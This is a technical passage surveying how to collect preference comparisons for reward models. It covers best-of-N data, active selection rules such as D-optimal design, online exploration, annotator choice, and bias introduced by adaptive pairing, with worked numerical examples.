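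Ratings can also put responses to different prompts on one scale, but they tend to be noisier than comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators judged the appearance of images. At least four of them agreed on 65.6% of direct comparisons, but on 52.7% of the same pairs when the winner was inferred from their ratings. In six of seven tasks, Shah and colleagues found fewer errors or disagreements in direct comparisons than in preferences inferred from ratings. Workers also took 44% to 73% as long to make comparisons as to give ratings. A modest number of ratings might still be enough to estimate offsets between prompts, with comparisons used to order the responses within each prompt.

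### Best-of-N preference data

Many developers draw N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the rest. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison of two random responses. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) study how the choice of N affects the reward model.

Their theory is simplest when the rejected response is a separate random draw. Let F(y) be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than y. If no single response is very common, the difference between the learned rewards of y and y′ is about

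(N − 1) · log [F(y) / F(y′)].

The order of the rewards is correct, but their size depends on N. The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. Larger margins make the order easier to learn. In reinforcement learning, however, moving from N = 2 to N = 16 multiplies every reward by 15, which has the same effect on the best policy as making the KL penalty 15 times weaker.

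When the rejected response comes from the same N responses as the winner and the judge makes no mistakes, the winner is always the better response. The same response therefore wins every time a given pair is compared, so fitting pushes the gap between their rewards toward infinity unless the rewards are limited.

A larger N narrows the range of quality that the comparisons cover. Both responses in a pair are below the median only if all N are, which has a probability of 2^(−N), or 25% for N = 2 and 1 in 65,536 for N = 16. A dataset of a few thousand comparisons with N = 16 therefore contains almost no information on which of two poor responses is worse.

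Pukdee and colleagues use the connectivity degree to measure how well the training pairs cover the pairs that matter later. Their bounds allow it to shrink exponentially as N grows, while margins grow only linearly. It need not keep shrinking indefinitely. If the rejected response is drawn separately, the comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best response and stays connected. If developers always pair the best response with the worst, the graph approaches a single link between those two.

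### Choosing N

In an experiment on synthetic data, larger values of N gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons onwards, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values, and with 131,072 comparisons it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. The test pairs covered all responses evenly, so poor coverage lowers accuracy especially sharply.

The reversal did not appear on real prompts from UltraFeedback, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses and a reward model judged them. Larger N helped when there were few comparisons, and the results for different values of N converged as the data grew, but N = 2 never outperformed larger N. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the test pairs were less evenly spread, so connectivity mattered less. The largest dataset may also have been too small to show a reversal.

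On UltraFeedback, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2.

| | N = 16 | N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Generated responses | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Judgements, if the judge sees two responses at a time | 30,720 | 8,192 |

Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating responses is the main cost. The last row weakens the case for a large N. They state that a knockout tournament finds the best of N responses in log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. With 16 responses, a tournament has four rounds and 15 comparisons. A large N therefore saves labels only if annotators can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as perhaps with images, or if the judge scores each response separately. If annotators do run a tournament, developers can train on all 15 results instead of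 keeping one pair.

### Changing which responses enter the comparisons

Developers can also change the mix of responses from which they draw the N candidates. According to the margin formula, two responses are easier to tell apart when more of the mix lies between them in quality. For example, with N = 4, the margin between a harmful response at the 5th percentile and an acceptable one at the 30th is 5.4. If adding mediocre responses moves the acceptable one to the 50th percentile while the harmful one stays at the 5th, the margin rises to 6.9.

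Pukdee and colleagues tested this with N = 4 and a randomly selected rejected response. On each of three datasets, they varied the share of responses in a given quality range and measured the reward model's accuracy.

| Dataset | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | More low-scoring responses | More high-scoring or fewer low-scoring responses |
| Reasoning (GSM8K) | Fewer medium-scoring responses | More high-scoring responses |
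| General (UltraFeedback) | Fewer medium- to high-scoring responses | More medium- to high-scoring responses |

The safety result supports the principle most clearly. Developers who filter out poor responses before annotation may be removing the comparisons that teach a reward model to recognise harm.

The other two results fit the principle less directly. For reasoning, the principle recommends many nearly correct solutions, yet accuracy rose when medium-scoring responses became rarer. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the language model's solutions were already strong, so even its medium-scoring responses were better than most wrong answers in the test set. For general data, they recommend spreading responses across the middle and upper range, and they read the result as evidence against concentrating them there. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on how the original responses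 compare with the test pairs. Developers would need to measure this for their own data before deciding which responses to add.

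## Choosing the next comparison from the current model

A design fixed before labelling can't respond to the results. If early comparisons show that one response is clearly worse than the rest, annotators keep judging it as often as planned. Active selection uses the results so far to decide what annotators judge next, in a loop:

1. Fit the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
2. Generate a pool of candidate pairs and score each by how useful its label should be.
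3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to annotators as a batch.
4. Add the new labels to the data and fit the model again.

As *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) points out, the classical Bradley–Terry model doesn't indicate which pair to compare next, so developers need a separate selection rule.

### Four selection rules

Let p be the fitted chance that the first response in a pair wins, r₁ and r₂ the fitted rewards, and z the difference between the two responses' features. Shen and colleagues describe these rules, among others. Each sum runs over the pairs in a batch, and each rule selects the batch with the highest value.

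| Rule | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Closest to 50/50 | Σ [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)] |
| Largest predicted difference | Σ \|r₁ − r₂\| |
| Largest spread of features | det(Σ zzᵀ) |
| D-optimal design | det(Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ) |

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the Fisher information. A larger determinant means a smaller confidence region for the reward model's weights.

If I is the Fisher information from earlier comparisons, adding one pair multiplies its determinant by

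1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀI⁻¹z.

Since zᵀI⁻¹z is the variance of the pair's margin, D-optimal design favours pairs with an uncertain margin and an unpredictable result. The spread rule has the same form without the factors p(1 − p).

In the length-and-citation example, 1,000 comparisons varied length and ten varied citations. Suppose the estimated weight for length is 0.2 and the response with more citations won nine of the ten citation comparisons. The estimated weight for citations is then log 9, or about 2.2.

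| Difference between the two responses | Fitted margin | Increase in determinant, spread rule | Increase in determinant, D-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of length | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three units of length | 0.6 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| One unit of citation use | 2.2 | 10% | 10% |
| Three units of citation use | 6.6 | 90% | 1.4% |

The 50/50 rule picks the pair that differs by one unit of length, although annotators have already judged a thousand such pairs. The difference and spread rules both pick the pair that differs by three units of citation use, for which the fitted model gives one result a probability of 99.9%. D-optimal design picks the pair that differs by one unit of citation use. For a single feature, it selects a margin of about 2.4, or a win probability of 92%, because a larger feature difference makes up for a more predictable result.

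The rules therefore treat a rarely compared response very differently. The 50/50 rule selects it only if its estimated reward is close to its opponent's, while the difference rule selects it if its estimated reward is extreme. Neither rule accounts for how much evidence supports the estimate. The spread rule selects the response for its unusual features, and D-optimal design does the same unless the predicted result is nearly certain.

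The spread and D-optimal rules, as Shen and colleagues first give them, account for only the new batch, so they would still divide it between length and citations despite the thousand earlier comparisons on length. A "past-aware" version of D-optimal design adds the information from earlier comparisons, as in the table.

Finding the best batch is impractical, because thousands of candidate pairs form an enormous number of possible batches. Shen and colleagues instead score each pair once against the whole pool and take the highest-scoring pairs. This is fast, but two nearly identical pairs get nearly the same score, so both can enter the batch even though the second adds much less.

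### Tests of the selection rules

Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts, formed a pool of about 20,000 candidate pairs, and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed embeddings, so retraining it on 10,000 comparisons took a few minutes. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

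Both versions of D-optimal design ranked 500 responses per prompt more accurately than the other methods and picked better ones. Their results also varied less between runs. Smaller batches helped both versions, since the model could update its estimates more often, but batch size had no clear effect on the other methods.

All these tests used a gold reward model in place of human judges, and human annotators may be less consistent on subtle differences. D-optimal design also cannot target a difference that the embeddings do not capture.

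Another family of rules separates disagreement between annotators from missing knowledge. Developers draw several plausible settings of the reward model's parameters and calculate

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

If half the settings give a response a 10% chance of winning and half give it 90%, the result is 0.37, so a label would be informative. If they all give it 50%, the result is zero. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents a way to sample the parameters of a neural reward model for this calculation. BatchBALD applies the same principle to whole batches, but it performed less well than D-optimal design in Shen and colleagues' tests.

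### Pairs whose order is in doubt

Classical designs are meant to reduce uncertainty everywhere. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that ordering a pair correctly requires only the sign of the reward margin. If the margin's whole confidence interval lies above zero, no further comparisons are needed to order the pair, however wide the interval is.

Their practical rule selects the pair with the largest value of

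half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated margin|.

This is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. Four pairs show how the choice can differ between rules.

| Estimated margin | Confidence interval | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that selects the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 | Widest interval |
| 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 | Zhao and Jun |
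| −1.5 | −3.3 to 0.3 | 0.3 | D-optimal design |
| 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | 0.15 | Closest to 50/50 |

The widest-interval rule is a step-by-step version of G-optimal design, which minimises the largest variance of any margin. Zhao and Jun's formal objective is to allocate labels so as to minimise the largest ratio of a margin's standard error to its true size. Because the true margins are unknown, their algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the margins, sets aside pairs whose margins are clearly away from zero, and requires more precision for the rest.

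They consider a case with d features where each pair varies only one feature and every feature has a weight of 1 except one, which has a small weight ε. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the widest-interval rule needs d/ε² labels and their practical rule needs d + 1/ε². For 100 features and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200. The widest-interval rule needs more because it keeps testing the 99 features whose signs are already clear.

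The formal algorithm orders every pair in the pool correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. The main term in the number of labels it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method, although the factor grows with the largest margin and is about 19 for margins up to 5. The algorithm also needs a warm-up stage to get a first estimate. For 100 pairs, 15 features, margins up to 1 and 95% confidence, the formula for this stage gives more than six million labels, whereas the version Zhao and Jun tested used 75.

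### Results for Zhao and Jun's rules

Tests of the practical rule used the original human labels in Anthropic's preference data. The reward model was a linear function of fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and each round added 50 labels. Over 50 runs, the rule gave more accurate reward models than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but improved little near the end. The 50/50 rule started slowly and nearly caught up.

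Zhao and Jun also used the reward models to choose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They evaluated the choices with two other reward models, and the new rule did better on average than every alternative under both. Its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A synthetic test of the formal algorithm shows how the 50/50 rule can create thin coverage. The pool contained 60 easy pairs that varied many features and 40 hard pairs that all varied the same combination of features. The 50/50 rule used most of its labels on the hard pairs and measured the other directions poorly, so it settled the order of far fewer pairs than the other methods did.

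These results are consistent with those of Shen and colleagues. D-optimal design is a strong choice while the reward model has learned little, but its advantage can shrink once most of the model's remaining mistakes are on close pairs.

### When the right order is not enough

When a response appears in few comparisons, the comparisons needed to rank it against another response can differ from those needed to estimate the gap between their rewards. Suppose a harmful response has an estimated reward 3 points below that of an ordinary one, with an interval from 1 to 5 points below. Zhao and Jun's rule treats the pair as settled. But as the earlier example of a rare harmful response showed, a policy trained under a KL penalty gives a response a much lower probability when its reward is 5 points lower than when it is 1 point lower. A developer training a policy therefore has reason to keep comparing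 the pair even though its order is already clear.

Close pairs can also use up labels that would matter more elsewhere. If the true rewards of two common responses differ by 0.05, about 6,400 direct comparisons are needed to make the margin twice its standard error, yet choosing the worse response loses only 0.05 points of reward. The formal objective still requires those labels because it counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally bad. The practical rule is less extreme because its score for a pair cannot exceed the half-width of the interval.

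Zhao and Jun acknowledge that the effect of reward accuracy on the final language model is still an open question. Their aim is close to what developers need when picking the best of several responses, but a better rule for reinforcement learning would also account for how much each uncertain reward could change the policy.

### The trap of extreme scores

The formulas imply that a rarely compared response can keep a mistaken score indefinitely, although this is a deduction rather than an experimental finding. Suppose a response lost its only comparison, against a well-established opponent, and training pushed its score to 5 below the opponent's. At that difference, p(1 − p) is about 0.007, compared with 0.25 for an even match. A rule that relies on this factor assigns almost no value to a second comparison, so it may never select one that could correct the score.

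The trap depends on how the rule uses earlier data. The table compares this response with another that won half of its 100 comparisons against the same opponent. Each row gives the value of one more comparison with that opponent.

| Selection rule | One loss, fitted difference −5 | 100 comparisons, even record |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to 50/50 (entropy) | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| D-optimal, new batch only | 0.007 | 0.25 |
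| D-optimal, past-aware, no prior | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| D-optimal, past-aware, prior only in the selection rule | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| D-optimal, past-aware, prior also in the reward fit | 0.19 | 0.01 |

Past-aware selection without a prior avoids the trap because the fitted probability also lowers the estimated information from the first comparison. The response's estimated variance is then about 150, which cancels the small value of p(1 − p). But when there are fewer comparisons than features, the Fisher information can't be inverted without a prior. If developers add a prior with variance 1 to the selection rule but fit the rewards without it, the estimated variance drops to about 1 and the trap returns. If they use the same prior in both places, the fitted difference becomes −0.40 and the rarely compared response gets priority again.

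Another remedy is forced exploration, in which developers reserve part of each batch for randomly chosen pairs or set a minimum number of comparisons for every kind of response. Zhao and Jun's warm-up also forces exploration at the start by covering the feature directions before any results can influence the selection.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) removes the dependence on fitted scores. When a user chooses among K options, the method replaces each option's estimated probability in the Fisher information with 1/K. For two options, p(1 − p) is then always 0.25, so an extreme score cannot rule out a comparison. The drawback is that annotators also judge some pairs whose results really are predictable.

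Developers can also sample from the posterior, the distribution of scores that remain plausible after the comparisons. Cercola and colleagues draw a set of rewards from it and select the response with the highest one, then choose a rival that is either strong or has an uncertain chance of beating that response. When the reward fit includes the prior, the response that lost once has about a 33% chance of drawing a higher score than its opponent. With a fitted difference of −5 and a standard error of 1, the chance is about one in three million, so posterior sampling helps only if the uncertainty estimate is reasonable.

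Their test used a 70-million-parameter language model, with another model in place of human annotators. With 1,400 comparisons, reward accuracy was between 57.7% and 59.7%, depending on how they chose the rival, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 comparisons, it was between 58.7% and 63.5%, compared with 54.9% for random pairs. The size of the gain is uncertain because the larger test was a single run and random selection did worse in it than with 1,400 comparisons.

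### Collecting comparisons while the policy trains

Active selection can also follow the policy as it changes. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model:

- **Offline:** collect all comparisons on the starting model's responses, then train.
- **Periodic:** collect comparisons on the latest policy's responses and retrain after every 25,600.
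- **Online:** update the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.
- **Information-directed:** train online, but choose which two responses to compare.

In the information-directed version, the policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small output networks predicts the result for every pair, and the judge compares the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the ensemble. Each member also includes a random network that stays fixed during training. These fixed networks keep the members from automatically agreeing on responses that the comparisons don't cover, as ordinary ensembles trained on the same data can.

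With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond their data. Choosing informative pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, which also comes from the rest of the method, including frequent updates and a small constant added to the training signal to stop the policy's performance from collapsing. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the experiment could not detect biases in that judge.

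The ensemble rule can have the same problem. Asghari and colleagues note that it assigns little expected information to a pair whose winner seems nearly certain. If the ensemble members' margins for one pair average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, their win probabilities differ by only about one percentage point. If the margins for another pair average zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the win probabilities differ by about five points, so the rule ranks the second pair higher even though its margin is much better known.

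Selection is also limited to the responses the policy writes. If each response has a 0.1% chance of being of a certain kind, about 320 of 20,000 prompts will have at least one example among their 16 responses. If an unlucky loss in a comparison reduces that chance to 0.001%, only about three prompts will.

### Evidence that random selection can be enough

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection when training policies with direct preference optimisation on newly generated responses. It tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. The active rule first chose prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then chose the pairs with the largest implied reward difference.

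The active rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. The active rule's clearest benefit was stability. When a 2-billion-parameter model was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while the active rule left the average almost unchanged.

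This is good evidence that active rules don't always save labels, but it does not test D-optimal design or the ensemble rule. Selecting the largest difference tends to produce predictable comparisons. The training method may also matter, since Asghari and colleagues could not get competitive results when they updated the policy without a separate reward model. Both studies used models as judges, so neither shows how much human labelling active selection would save.

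### Choosing the annotator as well

Some annotators are more reliable on certain topics. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together. They give annotator j a reliability b for each topic and set the chance of choosing the better response to

1 / (1 + exp(−b · margin)).

One comparison then contributes b² · p(1 − p) · zzᵀ to the Fisher information. For an even match, an annotator with b = 2 provides four times as much information as one with b = 1. But when the margin is 3, the annotator with b = 1 provides more than four times as much as the one with b = 2. At that margin, the more reliable annotator almost always picks the option with the higher reward, so the choice provides little information about the size of the margin.

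Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, their selection method achieves the smallest possible determinant of the estimated weights' covariance matrix. They combine it with a pessimistic policy whose shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for T labels, up to logarithmic factors. The main theory assumes that the annotators' reliabilities are known, but in practice developers must estimate them from earlier judgements. With 100 annotators and ten topics, they need 1,000 estimates, one for each annotator on each topic, and those based on few comparisons can be much too high or too low.

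### Bias from adaptive choice

When earlier results determine later comparisons, the usual formulas for bias and standard errors may no longer hold. Suppose four equally good responses, A to D, each have two comparisons. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D. An adaptive schedule then compares the winners with each other and the losers with each other. A beats C, and B beats D. With a normal prior of variance 1 on each score, A's fitted lead over D is 1.35.

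If the second round instead matches A with D and B with C, and A and B win, every response has the same number of wins as before, but A's fitted lead over D is only 1.21. The adaptive schedule gives a larger lead because A's second win came against another winner, which counts as stronger evidence in the model. But C's first win was luck too, so the adaptive schedule made the error larger.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, studied this problem in school assessment, where judges compare pupils' work. They simulated 100 pieces of work with 20 comparisons each, either pairing them at random or matching pieces with similar numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. They tested four forms of shrinkage. Two of these, which Glickman also describes, add imaginary results either between every pair or against a single average item.

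All four forms greatly reduced the bias under random pairing. Under Swiss pairing, only the form that adds imaginary results between every pair did. The bias also makes standard measures of reliability too high, so an assessment can look more precise than it is. Concern about this led one assessment company to make its schedule less adaptive and another to stop investigating its own adaptive method. Hamilton and Tawn propose simulating new results from the fitted scores to estimate the bias, then subtracting that estimate. This removed most of the bias in their tests.

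Zhao and Jun deal with the problem by collecting new labels. After their formal algorithm has finished choosing pairs, annotators judge all the pairs from its main rounds again, and the final reward model uses only the second set of labels. The confidence bound then holds because the new results did not influence which pairs were included, but those rounds need twice as many labels. A precaution that needs fewer labels is to set aside some randomly chosen comparisons as a test set. These can show whether the model's predicted win probabilities are too extreme, although they cannot correct the fitted rewards.
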